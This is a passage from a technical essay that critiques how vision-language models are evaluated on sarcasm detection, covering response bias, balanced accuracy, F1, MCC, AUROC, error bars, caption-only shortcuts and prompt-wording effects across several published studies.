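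PaliGemma's results show why both datasets are needed. Its 57% on SarcNet is only one point above the score for always answering "yes", but its 56% on MMSD2.0 is nine points above always answering "yes" and three above always answering "no", so it probably distinguished the posts to some extent. InstructBLIP and Gemma3 beat both constant answers on both datasets, so Basnet and colleagues' verdict of "moderate success" is fair for those two models. The zero-shot scores of the four models near a constant answer are no evidence that they can detect sarcasm.

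### Twelve models with published counts

*Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the counts that are missing here. The researchers tested 12 open models zero-shot on the MMSD2.0 test set, which has 1,037 sarcastic posts and 1,372 others. In the yes-or-no version of the task, each model had to analyse the caption, the image and the relation between them, then return a label, a short rationale and a confidence score. The researchers repeated this with three wordings of the prompt and took the majority label. Every model had a final label for every post.

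The columns below are calculated from the true and false positives and negatives that Chen and colleagues report for each model. The second column is the share of all posts that the model labelled sarcastic. A perfect model would label 43% of them sarcastic. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two columns after it, and F1 is for the sarcastic class.

| Model | Labelled sarcastic | Right on sarcastic posts | Right on other posts | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
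|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38% | 69% | 85% | 78.5% | 77.4% | 74% |
| InternVL2-76B | 46% | 76% | 77% | 76.9% | 76.8% | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46% | 69% | 72% | 70.5% | 70.3% | 67% |
| Phi-3.5 | 20% | 34% | 91% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16% | 22% | 89% | 59.8% | 55.1% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11% | 16% | 94% | 60.2% | 54.9% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 51% | 55% | 51% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 50% |
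| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88% | 90% | 14% | 46.4% | 51.7% | 59% |
| InternVL2-2B | 99% | 100% | 1% | 43.3% | 50.1% | 60% |
| InternVL2-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98% | 98% | 2% | 43.0% | 49.7% | 60% |
| SmolVLM | 62% | 57% | 35% | 44.5% | 46.0% | 47% |

InternVL2-8B labelled every post sarcastic with all three wordings, so its accuracy of 43.05% is the share of sarcastic posts in the test set. This shows that open models do sometimes give the same answer to every post on this task, which is one possible reading of Basnet and colleagues' table.

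LLaVA-1.5-7B also scored 43.05%, but its answers varied. It labelled 46 posts "non-sarcastic", 23 correctly and 23 wrongly, so it got as many right as InternVL2-8B. An accuracy equal to the base rate therefore does not prove that a model gave one answer throughout, although in practice the two models are equally uninformative.

Models from the same family can favour different labels. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 labelled 98% of posts sarcastic, while the 13-billion version labelled 16% sarcastic. For InternVL2, the share was 100% at 8 billion parameters and 46% at 76 billion. Chen and colleagues observe that the largest models were the most balanced, while smaller ones tended to favour one label.

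They also note that most models did well on the non-sarcastic posts, and conclude that literal meaning is easier for models to grasp. The second column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for some models. Llama-3.2-11B was right on 94% of the non-sarcastic posts largely because it called 89% of all posts non-sarcastic. Similarly, InternVL2-8B and Llama-3.2-11B disagree about posts mostly because their default answers differ. Such disagreements are poor evidence of differences in how the models perceive sarcasm, which Chen and colleagues set out to study.

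### What balanced accuracy adds

Balanced accuracy gives each label equal weight, however many posts carry it:

balanced accuracy = (*r*₁ + *r*₀) / 2

A model that ignores the posts and answers "yes" at random with probability *y* will be right on a share *y* of the sarcastic posts and 1 − *y* of the others. The average of these two shares is 50% for any *y*, so a model that always answers "yes", always answers "no" or flips a coin will score 50%, whatever the mix of labels.

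For Llama-3.2-11B, balanced accuracy is (168/1,037 + 1,283/1,372) / 2 = 54.9%. Its ordinary accuracy is 60.23%, about ten points above chance, but answering "no" every time would have scored 56.95% on the same posts. Qwen2-VL-72B did fairly well on both labels, so its ordinary accuracy (78.46%) and balanced accuracy (77.4%) are close.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend the measure for a related purpose, choosing an AI judge to estimate how often other models misbehave. They relate it to Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing, which equals *r*₁ + *r*₀ − 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If someone uses a model to compare how common sarcasm is in two communities, and the model's error rates are the same in both, the measured difference will on average be the true difference multiplied by J. A true difference of 20 points would appear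 as 2 with Llama-3.2-11B, which has a J of 0.10, and as 11 with Qwen2-VL-72B, which has a J of 0.55.

Balanced accuracy alone does not show whether a model favours one answer. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Llama-3.2-11B scored similarly, at 53.0% and 54.9%, but LLaVA-1.6 divided its answers almost evenly while Llama nearly always answered "non-sarcastic". Readers need the recall for each label, or the share of "yes" answers beside the base rate, to distinguish a model that guesses from one that favours one answer. Collot and colleagues likewise advise looking at the full table of counts.

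A model with low balanced accuracy can still have useful information about the posts. For example, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for most sarcastic posts and 0.7 for most others. It would then answer "yes" every time and have a balanced accuracy of 50%, although a cut-off of 0.8 would separate the posts well. Detecting this requires the token probabilities and a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, such as AUROC.

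Some statisticians prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and negatives. The coefficient is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. If a model always gives the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and software usually returns 0. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) favour the coefficient because a high value requires good results in all four cells of the table. Calculated from Chen and colleagues' counts, it is 0.56 for Qwen2-VL-72B, 0.32 for Phi-3.5 and 0.16 for Llama-3.2-11B.

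Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also prefer the Matthews coefficient to balanced accuracy, the measure that Collot and colleagues recommend. The choice matters little when the labels are nearly balanced, as in MMSD2.0, but more when sarcasm is rare. Suppose 5% of the posts on a platform are sarcastic and Qwen2-VL-72B keeps its current error rates. Its balanced accuracy will still be 77%, but four out of five posts that it flags will be sincere. The Matthews coefficient reflects those false alarms and drops from 0.56 to 0.31. Balanced accuracy stays the same when only the base rate changes, so it is better for comparing results across datasets with different base rates, while the Matthews coefficient is better for judging how a model would perform on one particular mix of posts.

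### How F1 can reward saying "yes"

The models rank very differently in the table's F1 column. InternVL2-8B, which gave the same answer for every post, has an F1 of 60%, and only three of the other eleven models score higher. Phi-3.5 has 47% and Llama-3.2-11B has 26%, although both did better than chance.

This follows from the definition of F1. Take a test set of *n* posts with a base rate *b*, and a model that knows nothing and labels *c* of the posts sarcastic at random. On average, *bc* of those labels will be right. F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of the model's positive answers and the sarcastic posts, so its expected value is

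F1 = 2*bc* / (*c* + *bn*)

The value rises as *c* rises. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by calling every item positive, whatever the base rate. At this test set's base rate of 43%, a model that labels a random tenth of the posts sarcastic has an expected F1 of 16%. The expected F1 is 46% if the model labels posts by coin flip and 60% if it labels every post sarcastic.

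F1 also rewards extra "yes" answers from models that do have information, though less strongly. Lipton and colleagues also showed that if a model's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 by answering "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is at least half of that best F1. A model whose best possible F1 is 74% should therefore answer "yes" at any probability of 0.37 or more, even though "no" is more likely to be right below 0.5.

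F1 was designed for searches where the items of interest are rare and the rest do not matter. In sarcasm detection, both kinds of error matter, and choosing "sarcastic" as the positive class is arbitrary. With "not sarcastic" as the positive class, InternVL2-8B would have an F1 of 0.

### A preference for a word or for a verdict

The counts show that a model favours an answer but not why. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the verdict in a yes-or-no answer from the word that expresses it and that word's position among the options. The study tested ten frontier models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, reversing each factor independently. Biases towards a form of response were widespread but differed between models, and the largest came almost entirely from the surface form.

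When asked whether a caption is sarcastic, LLaVA might answer "yes" because it tends to interpret captions as sarcastic or because it tends to say "yes" to any question. Asking "Is this caption sincere?" would distinguish these explanations, since a model that tends to interpret captions as sarcastic should now answer "no". Chen and colleagues' results show that a preference for the word "yes" is not the whole explanation, because their models had to write "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic". However, their prompt named "sarcastic" first, so the order of the options may also have affected the answers.

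Vision-language models often favour "yes" on other tasks. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on benchmarks that pair nearly identical questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". On Winoground, which asks whether a caption fits an image and pairs captions that differ only in word order, the model answered "yes" 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 53%, but it got both questions of a pair right only 7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

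Chan and colleagues traced part of this bias to the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Much of the weight goes to tokens that come before the image and carry little information, such as the marker for the start of the text. The team moved that weight to the image and the question in the last eight of the model's 32 layers. On Winoground, the share of "yes" answers fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 58%. The model got both questions right in 20% of pairs, a large improvement but still less than random guessing would achieve. Deleting the weight without moving it changed little.

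The bias also depends on the task. On MME, a benchmark that mostly tests recognition and general knowledge, the unmodified model answered "yes" less often than it should have, and moving the attention lowered its accuracy from 79% to 73%. Chan and colleagues think the model defaults to "yes" when it cannot decide from its overall impression of the image and text. This may often happen when it has to tell a sarcastic caption from a sincere one, but they did not test sarcasm, and their main results are for a single model family.

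Other studies confirm that models differ in which answer they favour. *VaPR* (2025) found a preference for "yes" in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on NaturalBench, another set of paired questions about images. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate preference for "no" when language models answered yes-or-no questions, with less bias in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Evaluators therefore have to measure response bias for each model and task before correcting for it, rather than assume that a model favours "yes".

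### How much of a difference is chance

Even a model without response bias would score somewhat differently on another sample of posts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. With an accuracy of 60% on 3,000 posts, the standard error is 0.9 points, so the interval extends about 1.8 points either way. If a model's unreadable replies reduce the sample to 2,000 posts, it extends 2.1 points.

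The difference between two models' scores has a larger error than either score alone, because both scores vary. Without results for individual posts, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. On SarcNet, InstructBLIP scored 67% and Gemma3 66%. The difference is 1 point, plus or minus 2.4, so it does not show which model is more accurate. On MMSD2.0, the same models differ by 4 points, which is larger than the margin of 2.5.

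These margins describe how well the scores generalise to similar posts. They include the randomness of a model's answers at a temperature above zero, but not label errors or the effect of prompt choice. A sample of 3,000 covers most of SarcNet's 3,335 posts, so it gives a much more precise score for SarcNet itself than for sarcastic posts in general.

A paired test gives a more precise comparison of two models that judged the same posts. An evaluator subtracts one model's score on each post (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the other's, then calculates the standard error of the average difference. The difference is zero when both models are right or both are wrong, so the result depends mainly on the posts that only one model got right.

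Suppose InstructBLIP got 30 more posts right than Gemma3 on SarcNet, which is the reported difference of 1 point. Two invented cases show how much depends on the overlap:

| Posts only InstructBLIP got right | Posts only Gemma3 got right | Difference and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 515 | 485 | 1.0 ± 2.1 points |
| 115 | 85 | 1.0 ± 0.9 points |

In the second case, the models nearly always succeed and fail on the same posts, so a lead of 30 is unlikely to be chance. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers need the models' answers to individual posts to tell which case applies. This is another reason to release those answers.

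Pairing two models' results on the same items usually makes the comparison more precise, because the same items tend to be easy or hard for both. Miller calls this gain "free", but response bias can reverse it. If one model always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no", exactly one of them is right on every post. On 3,000 posts from MMSD2.0, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracies would then be 3.6 points with pairing and 2.5 without. The difference itself would show only which label is more common in the sample. If LLaVA and BLIP2 did answer this way, BLIP2's 7-point lead on MMSD2.0 does not show which model is better at detecting sarcasm.

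Comparing many models also produces false positives. Seven models form 21 pairs, and each test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

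Mandujano Reyes compared six open language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. With an unpaired test, applying the same correction to the 21 pairs in Basnet and colleagues' study raises the smallest significant gap on MMSD2.0 from about 2.5 points to 3.8. InstructBLIP's zero-shot lead of 4 points over Gemma3 is just above that, but both scores are rounded to the nearest point, so the real lead could be between 3 and 5 points.

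## Testing whether a model reads the relation between image and caption

A statistically significant lead doesn't show how a model chose its answers. A model could score well on many posts by judging from the caption's style alone, or by calling a post sarcastic whenever the caption and picture disagree. Both methods rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't what the task is about.

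RoBERTa's results on MMSD and MMSD2.0 showed that captions carry much of the signal in sarcasm data. The problem has been worse in benchmarks outside sarcasm. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model has to tell an image's true caption from altered ones, and found that models with no access to the images outperformed the best vision-language models.

Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised the same worry about humour and sarcasm in *PunchBench*. In their example, the writer of a caption claims to enjoy flying and then complains about the legroom. The open model CogVLM2 correctly answered that the post contained a joke without seeing the picture, probably because the caption contradicts itself. Mukhametsharip and colleagues cite *PunchBench* as evidence that models can often answer such questions from the caption alone. But *PunchBench* gives only this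 one example and reports no scores for models tested without images, so it does not show how often this happens.

PunchBench's main test of whether a model reads the relation between image and caption is to rewrite the caption. The benchmark has 6,000 image-caption pairs, half of them with a joke. For each pair, GPT-3.5 wrote a synonymous caption that keeps the label and an antonymous one that reverses it. Accuracy fell on both kinds. The drop on synonymous captions is more informative because the correct answer stays the same. A model that repeats its first answer will lose points on antonymous captions through response bias alone.

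On PunchBench's yes-or-no questions, open models scored between 56.9% and 73.7% zero-shot, compared with 98.3% for people on a sample of 100. Another version shows two captions and asks which one makes a joke with the image, so a preference for "yes" cannot affect the result. Open models scored lower on this version, between 52.3% and 61.8%, where random guessing would score 50%. Some may have favoured whichever caption came first or second, which would pull their scores towards 50%.

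### One image with three captions

*PragMatch*, the test set that Mukhametsharip and colleagues built to separate sarcasm from accidental mismatch, has 1,000 images, each with three captions:

- **The sarcastic caption** is the original one, from a post in MMSD2.0's training set.
- **The literal caption** is a one-sentence description by the open model Gemma-3-27B. Its prompt allowed only visible content, including a brief mention of any text in the image.
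- **The mismatched caption** describes a different photo. CLIP found the five most similar-looking photos for each image. RelSim, a program that compares the relations shown in two images, then picked out one with low to moderate similarity. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the description.

For the bleak photo, the literal caption might be "A grey beach under heavy cloud" and the mismatched one "A man walks two dogs along a shoreline". The correct answer is "No" for both.

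The zero-shot prompt asks whether the caption is sarcastic with respect to the image. The token probabilities give each caption a sarcasm score, as described earlier, and a positive score counts as "Yes".

Paired accuracy is the share of images for which a model judges both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption correctly. Grouped accuracy requires the model to judge the literal caption correctly as well. The method follows *NaturalBench* (2024), a set of questions about ordinary photos. Each question comes with two images that need opposite answers, and a model that gives the same answer for both gets no credit.

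### The zero-shot results

Mukhametsharip and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then added the smaller Phi-3.5-vision and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. The first three columns show how often each model was right on each kind of caption. Accuracy covers only the sarcastic and mismatched captions, and it equals balanced accuracy because there are 1,000 of each.

| Model | Sarcastic | Mismatched | Literal | Accuracy | Paired | Grouped |
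|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 52.9% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4% | 96.7% | 39.2% | 53.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 56.6% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5% | 85.9% | 43.1% | 74.2% | 50.6% | 19.0% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.9% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 73.9% | 63.7% |

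InternVL2.5, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL missed most of the sarcasm. Qwen3-VL-32B did well on all three kinds of caption, and its paired accuracy was slightly above the two human annotators' 71.5%.

In tests by Mukhametsharip and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.6-7B called only 14% of the mismatched captions sarcastic, but 57% of the literal ones, which fit their images. These figures suggest that the team is wrong to conclude that the model treats any inconsistency between caption and image as sarcasm. The difference may come from how the captions were written, since Gemma produced the literal ones and an older LLaVA the mismatched ones. When the team rebuilt the benchmark from MMSD2.0's test split, it used Gemma for both kinds, and LLaVA was about equally accurate on the mismatched captions (59.5%) and the literal ones (59.4%).

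None of the six models called more than 30% of the mismatched captions sarcastic. The zero-shot results therefore give little sign that models equate mismatch with sarcasm, although most models called more of these captions sarcastic when the prompt asked for written reasoning. The zero-shot test could hardly have detected this confusion in three of the models, because they also answered "No" to nearly all the sarcastic captions.

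### What a low paired accuracy means

The paper compares paired accuracy with a chance level of 25%, the expected result of flipping a fair coin for each caption. Three of the models score below it, which Mukhametsharip and colleagues treat as evidence that these models do not understand the relation between image and caption. But a score below 25% may only reflect a bias towards one answer. A model that ignores the captions and answers "Yes" at random with probability *y* will get both right with probability *y*(1 − *y*). This is highest, at 25%, when *y* is one half. It falls to 9% when *y* is 0.1, and to 0 when the model always gives the same answer.

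Comparing paired accuracy with the product of the two per-caption accuracies shows how much the paired measure adds. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the product is 0.139 × 0.993 = 0.138, or 13.8%, and the paired accuracy was 13.4%. The last column below, also calculated from the published percentages, shows how often a model got both captions wrong, calling the mismatched one sarcastic and the sarcastic one not sarcastic.

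| Model | Product of the two accuracies | Paired accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.1% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.8% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 53.7% | 50.6% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 55.3% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.7% | 73.9% | 1.0% |

The product is within about three points of the paired accuracy for every model. The two could hardly be further apart for models that nearly always answer "No". Qwen2.5-VL was right on 139 sarcastic captions and wrong on 7 mismatched ones, so it had to get both right on between 132 and 139 images. Its paired accuracy of 13.4% therefore adds almost nothing to its 13.9% accuracy on sarcastic captions.

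The both-wrong column is more informative, because a model that answers without using the captions should get both right about as often as both wrong. Qwen2.5-VL gave different answers to the two captions for 136 images, and it was right on both for 134 of them and wrong on both for the other two. It rarely answered "Yes", but when it did, it nearly always chose the right caption.

Grouped accuracy does add information for this model. If its errors on the three captions were independent, it would get all three right for 11.7% of images, but the actual figure was 5.6%. Among the 134 images with a correct pair, it also got the literal caption right for 56, or 42%, compared with 85% over all images. Its "Yes" answers therefore cluster on certain images. Some of these images may contain a written joke, which Gemma's description would then repeat.

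### Good ranking and bad decisions

AUROC, the measure mentioned earlier for models that favour one answer, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sarcastic caption higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one. Chance is 50% and perfect ranking is 100%.

The six scores below are invented.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic captions | −1, −2, −3 |
| Mismatched captions | −2.5, −4, −5 |

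The sarcastic caption scores higher than the mismatched one in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. But every score is negative, so the model answers "No" all six times, and three of those answers are correct. Lowering the threshold for "Yes" from 0 to −3.5 would give five correct answers.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 90.0% for distinguishing sarcastic from mismatched captions (95% confidence interval 88.8% to 91.2%), although its accuracy was only 56.6%. The AUROC was 85.5% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B, 82.5% for Idefics2, 81.6% for Phi-3.5-vision and 66.9% for InternVL2.5. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest, at 93.5%.

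An AUROC also limits how bad the best threshold can be. Suppose no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above *a*. The share of sarcastic captions that the model catches then never exceeds its share of false alarms by more than 2*a* − 1. A curve of one share against the other has an area equal to the AUROC, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − 2(1 − *a*)²

With an AUROC of 90%, *a* must be at least 77.6%, so a suitable threshold would raise Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on these captions by at least 21 points. For InternVL2.5, the formula only guarantees that *a* is at least 59%.

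Moving the threshold corrects a model's general preference for "Yes" or "No", but not errors in how it ranks the captions. Finding the best threshold normally requires labelled captions. The result would then no longer be strictly zero-shot, because the labels would have influenced the answers, even though the prompt would contain no demonstrations and the weights would stay the same. An evaluator could avoid using individual labels by setting the threshold at the median score, but that relies on knowing that half of the captions are sarcastic.

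A threshold that works on one dataset may also fail on another. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested 11 systems that score whether generated text is faithful to its source. He calibrated each system on eight datasets and measured its accuracy on a ninth, repeating this for all nine. The average AUROC was 73.9% and the average accuracy 64.0%, though the two measures are not on the same scale. On one dataset, a system had an AUROC of 77.2% but an accuracy of only 21.3%. The best system overall also differed between the two measures.

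Mukhametsharip and colleagues cite *NaturalBench* for the claim that changing the threshold alone can raise accuracy by 35 to 40 points. Those gains were in paired and grouped scores and came from setting a separate threshold for each test sample. LLaVA-1.5-13B's share of questions answered correctly for both images rose from 38.6% to 86.2%. The procedure relied on knowing that the two images had opposite answers and forced the model to answer differently for each, so guessing would have scored 50% instead of 25%. *NaturalBench* acknowledges that this "violates the original task", since a user with a single image has no second one to compare. The results show that the model ranks the images within a pair well, but they don't show how accurate it would be with a fixed threshold.

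### Removing the image

If a model relies on the relation between image and caption, removing the image should lower its accuracy. Mukhametsharip and colleagues ran each model on the captions alone. The table shows paired accuracy on the main set and on the version rebuilt from MMSD2.0's test split, which also has 1,000 images.

| Model | Main set, with image | Main set, text only | Test split, with image | Test split, text only |
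|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.1% | 25.3% | 17.3% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.2% | 2.6% | 15.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.4% | 55.3% | 31.1% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 50.6% | 71.6% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.2% | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9% | 53.8% | 75.5% | 44.2% |

On the main set, three of the four original models did much better without the image. Mukhametsharip and colleagues concluded that the text was driving these models' predictions. But on the test split, all three did worse without the image, and removing it never helped Phi-3.5-vision or Qwen3-VL-32B.

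The comparison is also flawed because the question changed along with the input. The text-only prompt asked "Is the text sarcastic?", with no mention of a picture. A model that rarely answers "Yes" to one question may do so more often for the other, which can raise its paired accuracy. Reporting AUROC for the text-only runs would have helped to separate this effect from better discrimination.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) raises a more general objection to giving a model only part of its usual input. The answers could change because information is missing or because the input is unlike the model's training data. This objection is probably less serious for vision-language models, which are built on language models that can handle text alone.

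In the text-only test, a model that ignored the captions would average at most 25%, but five of the six models scored higher on the main set. They must therefore have used something in the captions that separates the sarcastic ones from the mismatched ones.

### Editing the caption

Mukhametsharip and colleagues also kept the image the same and changed three kinds of superficial cue in the caption: words such as "lol" and "ironic", social media style such as hashtags and capital letters, and statements about text in the image. If a model judges the relation between image and caption, adding or removing these cues should make little difference.

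Removing cues from the sarcastic captions usually had a small effect. LLaVA-v1.6-7B's accuracy on the affected captions fell from 90.2% to 88.2%, Qwen3-VL-32B's from 87.4% to 82.0%, and Idefics2's from 14.6% to 6.2%. These averages give equal weight to the three kinds of cue, although only 19 captions had a word to remove, while 638 had style cues. Each edit targeted only one kind of cue, so others could remain in the caption. On the test split, none of the six models lost more than two points.

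LLaVA recognised 90.2% of the sarcastic captions that had a cue, but only 62.5% of all the sarcastic captions. Removing the cue made little difference, so captions with cues may also be more obviously sarcastic in other ways.

Adding cues to the mismatched captions had a far greater effect. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer, which was still "No".

| Model | Unedited | Words added | Style added | Claim about visible text added |
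|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98.0% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 89.8% |
| Idefics2-8B | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3% | 78.9% | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.9% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 9.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70.1% | 11.9% | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 23.9% | 84.2% | 63.5% |

Adding a claim about visible text, such as "Visible text in the image says: 'Yeah, right.'", reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 85.9% to 9.4%. Adding words such as "lol" reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model on unedited captions, to 23.9%. The results for InternVL2.5 and Idefics2 barely changed, but both models answered "No" to almost everything, so this does not show that they checked the image.

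An edit that made a caption sarcastic would invalidate the test. Mukhametsharip and colleagues had three people check 150 edited captions, and the majority judged that the original label was still correct in 94% of cases. However, the sentence about visible text tests something slightly different from the other edits because it makes a false claim about the picture. A model that accepted the claim would have a reason to label the caption sarcastic, so the 9.4% partly reflects LLaVA's failure to check whether the words were there. "Lol" can also reasonably be treated as a sign of joking, but it should not outweigh a flat description of the wrong photo as often as it did for Qwen3-VL-32B.

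### Real tweets and machine-written descriptions

PragMatch has a serious shortcut. Mukhametsharip and colleagues trained a classifier on top of BERT, a text-only language model, using only the captions. It reached 99.6% accuracy and 99.3% paired accuracy on captions for images held out from training. This was possible because the sarcastic captions are real posts, while the others are tidy sentences written by models. The real posts have the spelling, spacing and placeholders of processed tweets, and 37.6% contain the marker that replaces a username.

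The shortcut affects AUROC as much as accuracy. A model that gave tweets higher scores than descriptions would have an AUROC near 100% without using the images. Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC of 90.0% shows that its scores contain information about the label, but that information may be about who wrote the caption. Qwen3-VL-32B's paired accuracy of 73.9% may also reflect who wrote the caption.

The BERT result does not prove that the models used the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) examined a similar problem in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using tests of whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time. They then rewrote the first sentence in 300 examples so that the correct answer changed. For five of the six kinds of change, a model trained on both sentences gave the new answer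 at least 76% of the time, so it had learned to use the first sentence even though it could often have answered correctly without it. For the sixth kind, it gave the new answer only 42% of the time.

A classifier trained on a benchmark can also learn patterns that a zero-shot model has never seen. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured this learning separately from what models already know by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in videos. It added almost nothing on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, yet GPT-4o already knew enough to answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. On PragMatch, the BERT classifier's 99.3% measures what a model could learn from the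 captions, while Phi-3.5-vision's much lower 31.4% in the text-only runs measures what that model can already do with them.

### Which findings hold up

The effect of adding cues is least affected by the style problem, because each comparison uses the same image and caption before and after an edit. The effect also recurred on the test split for the models that did answer "Yes". The claim about visible text reduced LLaVA's accuracy on mismatched captions from 59.5% to 1.0%, and added words reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's from 83.2% to 41.2%. Qwen2.5-VL lost only about eight points there with the claim about visible text and none with the other cues.

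Response bias also recurred. InternVL2.5, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL again caught only 16% to 32% of the sarcastic captions but were right on at least 96% of the mismatched ones. Qwen2.5-VL again ranked captions well but classified them poorly, with an AUROC of 94.0% and a paired accuracy of 31.1%. These results show that its default threshold is badly placed for this task, but not that it reads the relation between image and caption, since the test split also contrasts real tweets with machine-written descriptions.

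Several other findings from the main set did not hold on the test split. InternVL2.5's weak AUROC of 66.9%, which Mukhametsharip and colleagues attributed to a poor internal representation, rose to 88.8%. Idefics2 had ranked literal captions as more sarcastic than the sarcastic ones on the main set, but its AUROC rose from 14.2% to 74.0% on the test split. The advantage of text-only input and the larger effects of removing cues also disappeared.

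All six models recognised more of the sarcastic captions on the test split than on the training split, whereas the opposite would be expected if they had memorised the training labels. Cleaner test labels may be part of the reason, because the team that built the original MMSD checked them by hand but did not check the training labels.

A stricter test would give the same caption to two images, one that makes it sarcastic and one that makes it sincere. The caption "wow. what a great view!" could appear once with the bleak photo and once with a spectacular one. A model that used only the caption would give both the same answer, so its accuracy would be 50% and its paired accuracy 0. *NaturalBench* does this with factual questions, pairing each with two images that give it opposite answers. GPT-3.5 stayed at chance after being fine-tuned on the benchmark's questions and answers without the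 images, although the same procedure had worked well on several older benchmarks.

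## How the wording and language of the prompt change the answers

When Mukhametsharip and colleagues removed the images from *PragMatch*, they also reworded the question, so nobody can tell which change moved the scores. The same problem affects any comparison between studies that used different prompts. Prompts for one dataset can differ in three ways:

- **A paraphrase** changes the words but not the question. "Is this caption sarcastic?" and "Does this caption express sarcasm?" should get the same answer.
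- **A reframing** asks a different question about the same post. "How well could this caption be read as sarcastic?" may deserve a high score even if the caption is probably sincere.
- **A change of format** alters the form of the reply, for example from one word to a record with a label, a reason and a score.

If a paraphrase or a new format changes the model's verdict, its accuracy score partly reflects how the prompt was written. Reframing can change the question itself, so a different verdict may only mean that the model answered the new question.

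### Rewordings that should not matter

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven open models whether content was safe or unsafe. They worded the question 15 ways and calculated the probability of "unsafe" from the token probabilities each time. For a typical item, the 15 probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. An item that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 can easily get opposite verdicts from two wordings, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Models also made more mistakes on the items whose probabilities varied most.

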